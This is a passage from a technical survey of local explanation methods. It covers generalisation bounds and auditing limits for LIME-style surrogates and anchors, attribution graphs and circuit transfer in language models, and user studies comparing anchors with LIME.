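Take a sample $S$ of $m$ real inputs that played no part in training the model. Suppose the outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample,

$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g) \le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m E_{x'\sim N_{x_i}}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x_i)-g_{x'}(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr] + 8B\,\rho_S\,\hat{\mathcal R}_S \ln m + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

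The sum is the mirrored error on the sample, so the remaining terms limit how much larger this error can be on new inputs. $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions used as explanations, which measures how well they can match random labels. For linear functions with limited weights, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

The disjointedness factor $\rho_S$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. If $p_i$ is the density of the source points drawn around $x_i$, then

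$$\rho_S = \int \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(x')^2}\;dx'.$$

Suppose there are 100 sample points. If they all have the same neighbourhood, with density $p$, the square root equals $p$ and the integral is 1. If no two neighbourhoods overlap, only one density is nonzero at any place, and the square root there is $p_i/10$. Each of the 100 neighbourhoods contributes 1/10 to the integral, so the total is 10. In general, $\rho_S$ lies between 1 and $\sqrt m$.

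Li and colleagues also show that $\rho_S = 1/\sqrt q$ in a simple intermediate case, where every neighbourhood covers the same share $q$ of the population. The table applies this formula to 10,000 sample points.

| Share covered by each neighbourhood | Sample points in each | $\rho_S$ | $\rho_S/\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1 |

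The last column is one divided by the square root of the number of sample points in each neighbourhood. So apart from the logarithm, the bound is about what one would expect if each explanation were learned only from the sample points in its own neighbourhood.

A simple function can match the model closely on the sample in a narrow neighbourhood, but there are too few points to show that the match will carry over to new inputs. A wide neighbourhood has plenty of points, but a simple function may not be able to match the model across all of them.

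The same approach limits the model's own test error. The difference between the model's output and the true label $y$ is at most the difference between the model and an explanation plus the difference between the explanation and $y$. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, Li and colleagues can bound the test error by

$$\frac4m\sum_{i=1}^m \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{MNF}(f,g) + 4\,\mathrm{MNF}_S(f,g) + O\bigl(B\rho_S\hat{\mathcal R}_S\ln m\bigr),$$

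where $\mathrm{MNF}_S$ is the mirrored error on the sample. Here the sample can be the model's own training data. The complexity of the model, which is very hard to assess for a neural network, does not appear. If simple functions can imitate a network over wide neighbourhoods, a low training error thus ensures a fairly low test error.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several regression datasets and fitted linear explanations with neighbourhoods of different widths. For some widths, $\rho_S$ grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, well below the worst case of $m^{0.5}$, without a sharp rise in the mirrored error. At that rate, $\rho_S/\sqrt m$ falls as $m^{-0.3}$, so halving it takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times as much for the corresponding term for a single global function.

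They also fitted explanations on one half of the test data and checked them on the other half. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the first half rose steadily, but the error on the second half always fell over some range of widths. On most datasets the gap between the two errors also narrowed with width, as the theorem predicts. Choosing the width with the lowest error on the first half would therefore make the neighbourhoods too narrow.

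The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical limit on the error. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is exactly $1/\sqrt m$, and $\rho_S$ is exactly $m^{0.2}$. With 10,000 points, the complexity term is about 4.6, although a squared error can't exceed 4. With a million points, it is still about 1.75. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how width and sample size affect the error.

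The bound also becomes trivial when there are many features, because neighbourhoods of practical width then hardly overlap and $\rho_S$ is close to $\sqrt m$. The theorem covers MAPLE only indirectly, because MAPLE doesn't minimise the mirrored error. And the theorem bounds only an average over all inputs, so the explanations for a particular group of people could be much worse.

### How an average can hide errors near the input

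An average over distances can also be misleading. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found surrogates that matched their model better far from the explained input than near it. The model was a neural network that separated two groups of points in a plane. For each of 50 inputs near the network's decision boundary, the paper fitted a logistic regression to copies of the input altered by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, then compared the two models' predicted probabilities on fresh copies.

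| Distance from the input | Share of copies | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.054 |

The error near the input was twice the overall error, and even a surrogate with no error within 0.3 of the input would reduce the overall error only from 0.054 to 0.049.

The surrogate's squared error was 74% lower overall than that of always predicting the same probability, but only 26% lower near the input. The gap may often be smaller, since inputs on the decision boundary are a hard case and the neighbourhood was wide. But copies close to the input become far rarer as the number of features grows. With ten features and the same noise, fewer than two in a billion would fall within 0.3 of it. The mirrored measure has the same weakness when its neighbourhoods are wide.

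### Auditing explanations without access to the model

People outside a company usually can't compute any of these errors, because they see only the decisions and explanations it gives out. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could still catch a company that makes up its explanations. In their example, a firm screens job applicants with a secret model. The applicants pool their data, decisions and explanations, and an auditor checks whether the explanations match the decisions.

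Each explanation consists of a region $R_x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should agree with the model there. In an anchor, for example, the region is a box and $g_x$ always makes the same prediction. The local error of an explanation is the share of real inputs in its region for which $g_x$ and the model disagree. The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local error of at least $\gamma$. The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region.

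Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share of bad explanations. The theorem covers strict audits, with $\varepsilon$ below 1/48. For any auditing method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that there are a model and a set of explanations for which the method fails at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}$$

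data points. (The constants come from their proof.) With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and regions that each hold a millionth of the population, about 12,800 applicants are not enough. With regions a thousand times smaller, even 7 million are too few.

To see why, suppose every explanation at company A is wrong for 10% of the people in its region. At company B, half the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20%. If the threshold is 15%, company A has no bad explanations, while half of company B's are bad. But at both companies, 10% of the decisions contradict their explanations, so an auditor who never sees two applicants from the same region can't tell the companies apart.

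Two applicants from the same region would help tell the companies apart, since the chance that both decisions contradict the explanation is 1% at company A and 2% at company B. The proof constructs harder cases, which can't be told apart until many applicants share a region, about two dozen when both tolerances are 0.01.

The result is a worst case, and a particular company may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that always works with enough data, and the amount it needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. Both results show that locality matters, but the amounts of data they give are far apart. For a threshold of 10%, tolerances of 0.01 and regions of a millionth, the proof that the method works requires more than 100 trillion points.

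The size of the regions depends on the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with $d$ features in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball either has a local error of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 20 features, that fraction is less than a billionth. Anchors for simple tables can be much easier to audit, because a single rule often covers many people. This framework doesn't apply to SHAP, because SHAP explanations don't come with regions.

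Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. More access helps, but an auditor who has the whole model may still need a lot of data. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to predict the average label in each input's neighbourhood. For an anchor, this average gives the precision, so the results apply directly to auditing anchors.

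They prove that the task is possible with a finite sample exactly when two numbers are finite. Both numbers are sizes of independent sets, meaning sets of inputs none of which lies in another's neighbourhood:

- $\alpha_1$ is the size of the largest independent set on which the possible models can produce every combination of labels.
- $\alpha_2$ is the size of the largest independent set in which each input has a neighbour to which some one model gives the opposite label.

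An expected squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires a sample size of about $(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. If an explainer divides the inputs into a million separate regions, a set with one input from each is independent, so $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ can be as large as a million. This supports the earlier finding that small regions are hard to audit.

When the auditor knows the model, $\alpha_1$ is zero, but $\alpha_2$ can still be large. Suppose the model accepts one common type of applicant and refuses a thousand other types, and the neighbourhood of each refused type contains only that type and the accepted one. The average in each neighbourhood depends on how common the refused type is, which the auditor can't learn from the model alone. By querying the model, as in Ecertify, an auditor can test as many artificial inputs as they like, but they also need data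 about real people to find out how often an explanation is right for them.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues ask whether a correct explanation gives its recipient any information about the model's outputs on other inputs. They start with the class $\mathcal F$ of models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Knowing the prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows this class to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same output at $x_0$. Knowing the explanation as well narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.

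Now draw a random list $S$ of other inputs, and write down every combination of outputs that the models in each class can produce on it. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}\big|_S \subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}\big|_S,$$

meaning that the explanation rules out at least one combination that the prediction alone allowed. For a linear model, the gradient (the slope in each feature) and one prediction determine the whole function, so the explanation is as informative as possible.

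The results for more flexible models are mostly negative. The table also includes counterfactual explanations, which identify an input that would have received a different outcome.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | there are known limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
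| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | the model is a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |

Gradients fail because a function's slope at a single point can be misleading. The function $10x + 0.001\sin(20000x)$ has a slope of 30 at $x=0$ but never differs from $10x$ by more than 0.001. A limit on how fast the slope changes rules out such wiggles. If the slope at $x_0$ is 10 and can't change by more than 20 per unit of distance, then moving 0.1 to the right must raise the output by between 0.9 and 1.1.

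In the common version of SHAP that fills in unknown features independently, the scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random new input almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs at the new inputs and still have the same SHAP scores at $x_0$. A tree limited to depth $K$ has less freedom to change its outputs because it has at most $2^K$ leaves.

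Anchors fail for a similar reason. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, the model gives a different output in 5% of the box. Any finite list of inputs has zero volume in a continuous box, so a deep tree could give a different output on every input in the list while the anchor's precision stays at 95%. This can't happen if the anchor has 100% precision.

### Certainty and probability

These negative results matter less in practice, where the model already exists when a new input arrives. Günther and colleagues instead fix the list of inputs first and then look for a model that fits both the explanation and the chosen outputs. If an anchor's true precision is 95%, a random new person who meets its conditions will get the predicted outcome with 95% probability. This is useful to know, although the outcome isn't certain for any one person. Günther and colleagues leave the extension to such high-probability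 conclusions for future work.

The bound by Li and colleagues gives this weaker kind of guarantee. It holds for models of any complexity, but it requires checking the explanations on real data and applies only on average across new inputs.

Calling an explanation "informative" is also a weak claim, because the explanation only has to rule out outputs in a tiny neighbourhood. For example, 100 boosted trees of depth 3 are equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 300 and up to $2^{300}$ leaves, so knowing this limit hardly helps in practice. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They also say that uninformative explanations can still help people explore data or debug code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

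### Why a finite collection doesn't help

Günther and colleagues prove that if a single gradient, SHAP score or counterfactual is uninformative for a class of models in the table, any finite number of them is uninformative too. The same is true of imperfect anchors that don't overlap. Each explanation constrains the model so little that a flexible model can satisfy all of them and still produce any outputs on another finite list of inputs.

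Averaging SHAP scores over a finite dataset can't avoid this problem, because the average contains no more information than the scores themselves. The safe-discard theorem avoids it only by making assumptions about the scores over the whole extended support, so anyone who applies the theorem to a finite shuffled table is again relying on probability.

A collection of explanations is much more useful when a limit on the model's behaviour is known. In the gradient example, where the slope changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, a linear explanation that matches the model at its source is accurate to within 0.1 up to a distance of 0.1. Five explanations would cover all inputs between 0 and 1. But with ten features and the same limit, covering all inputs would take at least $5^{10}$ explanations, or nearly 10 million. Real inputs may occupy only a small part of that space, which would reduce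 the number.

### When conditions change from year to year

The bound on mirrored error assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the sample. In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) tested a case where this assumption may fail, using maize field trials. The data included over 107,000 observations from about 270 environments, each one location in one year.

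They described every environment by 16 measures, such as heat during flowering and the water stored in the soil. An explanation was a list of 16 numbers giving the direction and strength of each measure's effect. A regression supplied the directions, and SHAP values helped set the strengths. For each year from 2019 to 2023, they built one explanation from the five previous years and another from the year itself. They compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

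They did this at two levels. Main-effect explanations concerned the average yield in an environment, and interaction-level explanations concerned how strongly yield there depended on the plants' genes, measured along the main axis of genetic variation.

| Cosine similarity | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, median for 2019–2023 | 0.831 | 0.295 |
| Yield, range for 2019–2023 | 0.736 to 0.962 | 0.006 to 0.822 |
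| Yield, 2024 | 0.811 | 0.271 |
| Yield, environments split at random | 0.793 | 0.512 |
| Grain moisture, median | 0.907 | 0.859 |

The main-effect explanations carried over well from year to year, but most of the interaction-level ones did not. Before the 2024 test, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi fixed their method and forecast a main-effect similarity of 0.831, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942. The result fell within that interval. They made no forecast for the interactions because the earlier results had varied so much.

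Noisy measurement doesn't seem to account for all of the difference. When the plants in each environment were split into two halves to check how reliably the genetic effect could be measured, the correlation between the halves was 0.798 in 2020, when the interaction-level explanation failed almost completely, and 0.352 in 2019, when it carried over well. Rebuilding the explanation from resampled data within the same context gave similarities of 0.77 to 0.95 for the 2020–2023 comparisons, compared with 0.01 to 0.36 across years.

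An ordinary random split can hide the problem. The one in the table put environments from the same year on both sides of the comparison, which made the interaction-level explanations look much more dependable than they were for a future year. The main-effect result didn't improve. Anyone who plans to use an explanation in later years should therefore test it on later years.

The results for grain moisture show that detailed explanations don't always fail. The study covers only one crop and a few years, and the 2024 test had 22 environments for estimating the effects of 16 measures. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi also estimated a new explanation for each target year, so changes in the fitted model may account for some of the difference. Their results therefore test whether an explanation holds as a claim about maize. To test whether explanations of one fixed model still hold when the weather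 changes, they would have to keep that model and check its old explanations against its outputs for the new year.

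## Explanations of single prompts in language models

A language model takes a prompt and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. LIME or anchors can show which words of the prompt mattered, but anyone with access to the model's internals can also trace the steps between the prompt and the output. An attribution graph is a local explanation that does this by mapping which internal features drove the output on one prompt and how they affected each other. Here, "feature" means a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something recognisable, such as the mention of a sport, rather than a column in a table.

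The same two questions about local explanations arise for language models. Researchers want to combine graphs from many prompts to learn how a model usually does a task, and to find out whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another. They mostly study the second question with circuits. A circuit is a small set of the model's components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour by itself.

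### Building an attribution graph

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Many MLP neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, in *Circuit Tracing*. Their largest, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

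In a small 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the surrogate left the most likely next token unchanged on only 50% of test prompts, although the test excluded prompts where the model was very confident. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the surrogate to that prompt. They fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. The adjusted surrogate then gives exactly the same output as the model.

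The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the input to $t$. Because attention and normalisation stay fixed, these effects are linear, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. The feature is active if this input exceeds a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step removes the least influential parts. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

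For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths to "basketball". One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from the name to features about basketball. Suppressing either group of features in the real model greatly changed the output but had much less effect on the other group, as the graph predicted.

### Why a graph holds for one prompt

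The error terms would make the graph match the model exactly on the explained prompt even if the transcoder were useless, much as a constant explanation matches any model at its source point. The match is therefore not evidence that the graph is right. On another prompt, the same error terms would no longer correct the transcoder's errors.

The edges also depend on the attention patterns. Suppose a feature on an early word has an activity of 3, and an attention head carries its effect to the last word with a strength of 2. If the head puts 90% of its attention on the early word, the edge is $3 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 5.4$. If a different prompt reduces that attention to 10%, the edge falls to 0.6, although the feature is just as active and the model's weights haven't changed. The graph can't predict this fall because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. For the same reason, when Claude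 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model had recognised the right year.

The graph normally includes only active features, so it can also miss inactive features that matter just as much, similar to how linear explanations miss threshold effects. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features that lead to a "can't answer" response. A graph about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed features, but they would determine the answer for the invented name "Michael Batkin".

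### Reading connections off the weights

Part of each connection is the same for every prompt. If two features act on the same token, the direct effect of one on the other depends only on how well the direction the first writes matches the direction the second reads. Ameisen and colleagues call the strength of this match a virtual weight, $V_{st}$. A full table of virtual weights is an incomplete global explanation because it leaves out everything that travels through attention, and many of its entries are misleading.

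The misleading entries arise because the model has far more features than dimensions to store them in. Three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has a virtual weight of $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$, even if the two features never occur in the same text. Researchers call such connections interference. Many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to concepts with no clear relation to games.

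One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{E[a_s a_t]}{E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

This gives a weight of zero to pairs of features that are never active together, and many more of the game feature's top connections then made sense. But it also erases real inhibition, because if one feature always keeps another off, their connection gets a weight of zero too.

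Restricting the range of prompts worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5. This is a global explanation over a stated part of the inputs, though it still describes the surrogate rather than the model itself.

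Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, go back to a one-layer model to identify individual interference weights and measure whether they help or harm its performance. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the need for a surrogate, arguing that researchers can interpret most neurons directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate particular incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time. These investigations need good local explanations, whether or not anyone can combine them into a global one.

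### Recognising faulty reasoning steps

Combining graphs requires matching their parts, which is harder than aggregating anchors over text, where the same word can recur in many documents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so they grouped related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates this grouping for a whole dataset of prompts.

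*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports more overlap in graphs that trace how a model represents concepts such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. These features could still appear in only a minority of the graphs. For example, if a random feature appeared in 1% of them, a feature that appeared 21 times as often would be in 21%.

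Researchers can also compare graphs without matching features. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* to detect mistakes in step-by-step reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta. They made one graph per step and reduced it to summary statistics, such as the number of active features, their average strength, their spread over the layers and how densely they were connected. They then trained boosted trees on these statistics to distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

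They used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. This is the probability that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
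| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

When trained and tested on the same task, the graph method beat every alternative, but it transferred poorly to new tasks. Only one of the six transfers beat the best method without graphs, and two were worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered the score on the Boolean problems by more than ten points. The pattern across graphs is therefore mostly specific to each task, and using it requires labelled mistakes from that task.

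Even within a task, the method raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the mistakes, it would also flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and about 80% of the correct steps in GSM8K. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, or 20 in 10,000, and catching 19 of those 20 would mean flagging about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and present it as a way to study errors.

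Leaving out the statistics on the graphs' connections lowered the arithmetic score surprisingly little, from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out those on the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3. The most concrete result also came from the activity of single features. In one problem, the model multiplied before finishing a sum in brackets, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model did the steps in the right order. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature, but two cases are too few to tell how often such repairs work.

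### Grouping prompts by their circuits

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) clusters circuits, much as SpRAy clusters relevance maps of images. The method traces a separate circuit for each prompt and explains why each attention head attends where it does, which attribution graphs don't explain. It doesn't trace what caused the MLPs' outputs. The paper applies the method to indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary".

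The distance between two circuits was the share of connections they didn't have in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed more clusters, which were smaller and depended on the wording of the prompts. A pattern found in one model may therefore not exist in another that does the same task.

Franco and colleagues then picked the most typical circuit in each cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. In both GPT-2 clusters, the same attention head copied the correct name to the output, but it received different information in each. If the correct name came second, earlier heads had marked it as the second item of a pair. If it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues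 call them suggestive. About 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed their statistical test of interpretability, compared with only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

Most circuit research doesn't group prompts first, but averages the scores of all prompts to get one circuit per task. Even if that circuit is highly faithful, it may not be one mechanism, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 if a circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 if it does only as well as having no circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on recalling which object is in which box, and a circuit for the boxes scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15%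 only to the one for addition and 55% only to the one for boxes.

To fix this, they cluster the prompts by their individual scores before averaging, then find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect such clusters within ordinary datasets too. Its 1,000 circuits from GPT-2 small, each for one sentence of the same grammatical task, fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates.

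### Testing a circuit on other prompt formats

The best-known circuit for indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, supposedly finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail. Adding "Mary was happy" to the example above makes both names occur twice, and adding another sentence about Mary makes her name occur three times. The table shows the log probability of the correct name minus that of the other name, for the full model and for the circuit.

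| Correct name occurs | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain because researchers test a circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with an average. The circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the second "Mary", because the original prompts had no second "Mary". In the test it therefore detected only the repetition of "John", and always correctly discarded that name. The full model detects both repetitions, which makes it less certain. A test that only counted correct answers would have missed the problem, since the circuit was almost always correct.

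Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits had the same 26 components as the original and all 110 of its connections, plus 10 or 20 more. This overlap looks like strong evidence for one general mechanism, but it is compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding of two in the same model, because they also compared the signals that pass between components. Nainani and colleagues also found some sign of this difference, since the model did better when the correct name came first, but their overall figures average the two orders.

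A reused component may not do the same job each time. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HeadVis* that an attention head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what one would infer from a single narrow task.

In the broadest test of transfer, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on another variant of the same task, in up to three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

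| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Fails both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

172 of the 272 transfers worked, counting each direction separately. Some failures may be small, since any shortfall beyond noise counts as a failure, but others were large. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth object.

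The overlap between two circuits' connections is a poor guide to whether each circuit works on the other's prompts, though measuring it takes less computation than testing them. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.45 where neither did. This makes results like those of *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) hard to interpret. The paper reworded prompts that ask a model to rate text and found that the old and new circuits always shared over 45% of their combined components. Two circuits of 100 components each would therefore have more than 62 in common, but this doesn't show whether the old circuit would still work on the reworded prompts.

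For a single new prompt, one can check whether the model uses the known circuit. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) did this with circuits found on sums written in digits and problems written in words. Models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they didn't use the digit circuit, but they could also fail when they did use it, so the check predicts failure better than success.

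## Whether people can apply an explanation to a new case

Even when an explanation holds for a new input, the reader has to apply it correctly. Researchers test this by showing people explanations of what a model did with some inputs and asking them to predict what it will do with others. Some explanations improve these predictions a great deal, but in several studies explanations hardly helped.

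### Testing predictions instead of asking for opinions

The test has two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. Recent work, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), uses the counterfactual version to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

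A forward test can easily overstate how well people understand a model. If people see the explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict, it may give away the answer, since a LIME explanation usually includes the predicted probability. People can also score well without understanding the model. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who always gives the true answer will predict 83% of its outputs correctly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a task where neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could help.

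Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they can apply it, though it is much easier. Hase and Bansal had people rate on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether people could correctly predict the model's output. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction.

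### The anchors user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors against LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The test used three models. One predicted income from tabular data, another used tabular data to predict whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and the third answered questions about two pictures.

For each tabular model, the students first looked at ten predictions without explanations. They then saw one explanation, and later two, and predicted the model's output for ten new cases after each round. For each picture, they predicted the answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

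The table gives LIME's result first in each pair. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, calls these three measures precision, coverage and effort.

| Task | Correct when they predicted | Share of cases predicted | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% / 100% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% / 87.4% | 78.5% / 62.3% | 37.8 / 10.5 |
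| Rearrest, one explanation | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 72.9% / 95.8% | 63.1% / 45.4% | 24.4 / 19.2 |
| First picture | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 11.1 / 3.7 |

With anchors, students were right at least 87% of the time on every task, and they were always faster. With LIME, their precision varied widely. On the first picture, LIME seems to have given them false confidence. Without explanations, they answered 39.8% of the questions and got 61.5% of those right, but with LIME they answered 71.5% and got 57.5% of those right.

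The main reason is that a rule includes the conditions under which it applies, so students could tell when to answer "I don't know", while LIME's weights have no such conditions. Adding up weights also takes longer than checking conditions. Rules are also easy to combine. A second anchor raised the share of cases that students predicted by about 20 percentage points for both tabular models.

However, precision leaves out the cases that students declined to predict. With one explanation of the income model, LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while anchor users predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. LIME users made more correct predictions on all six tasks. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong prediction does much more harm than no prediction.

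### When people must always answer

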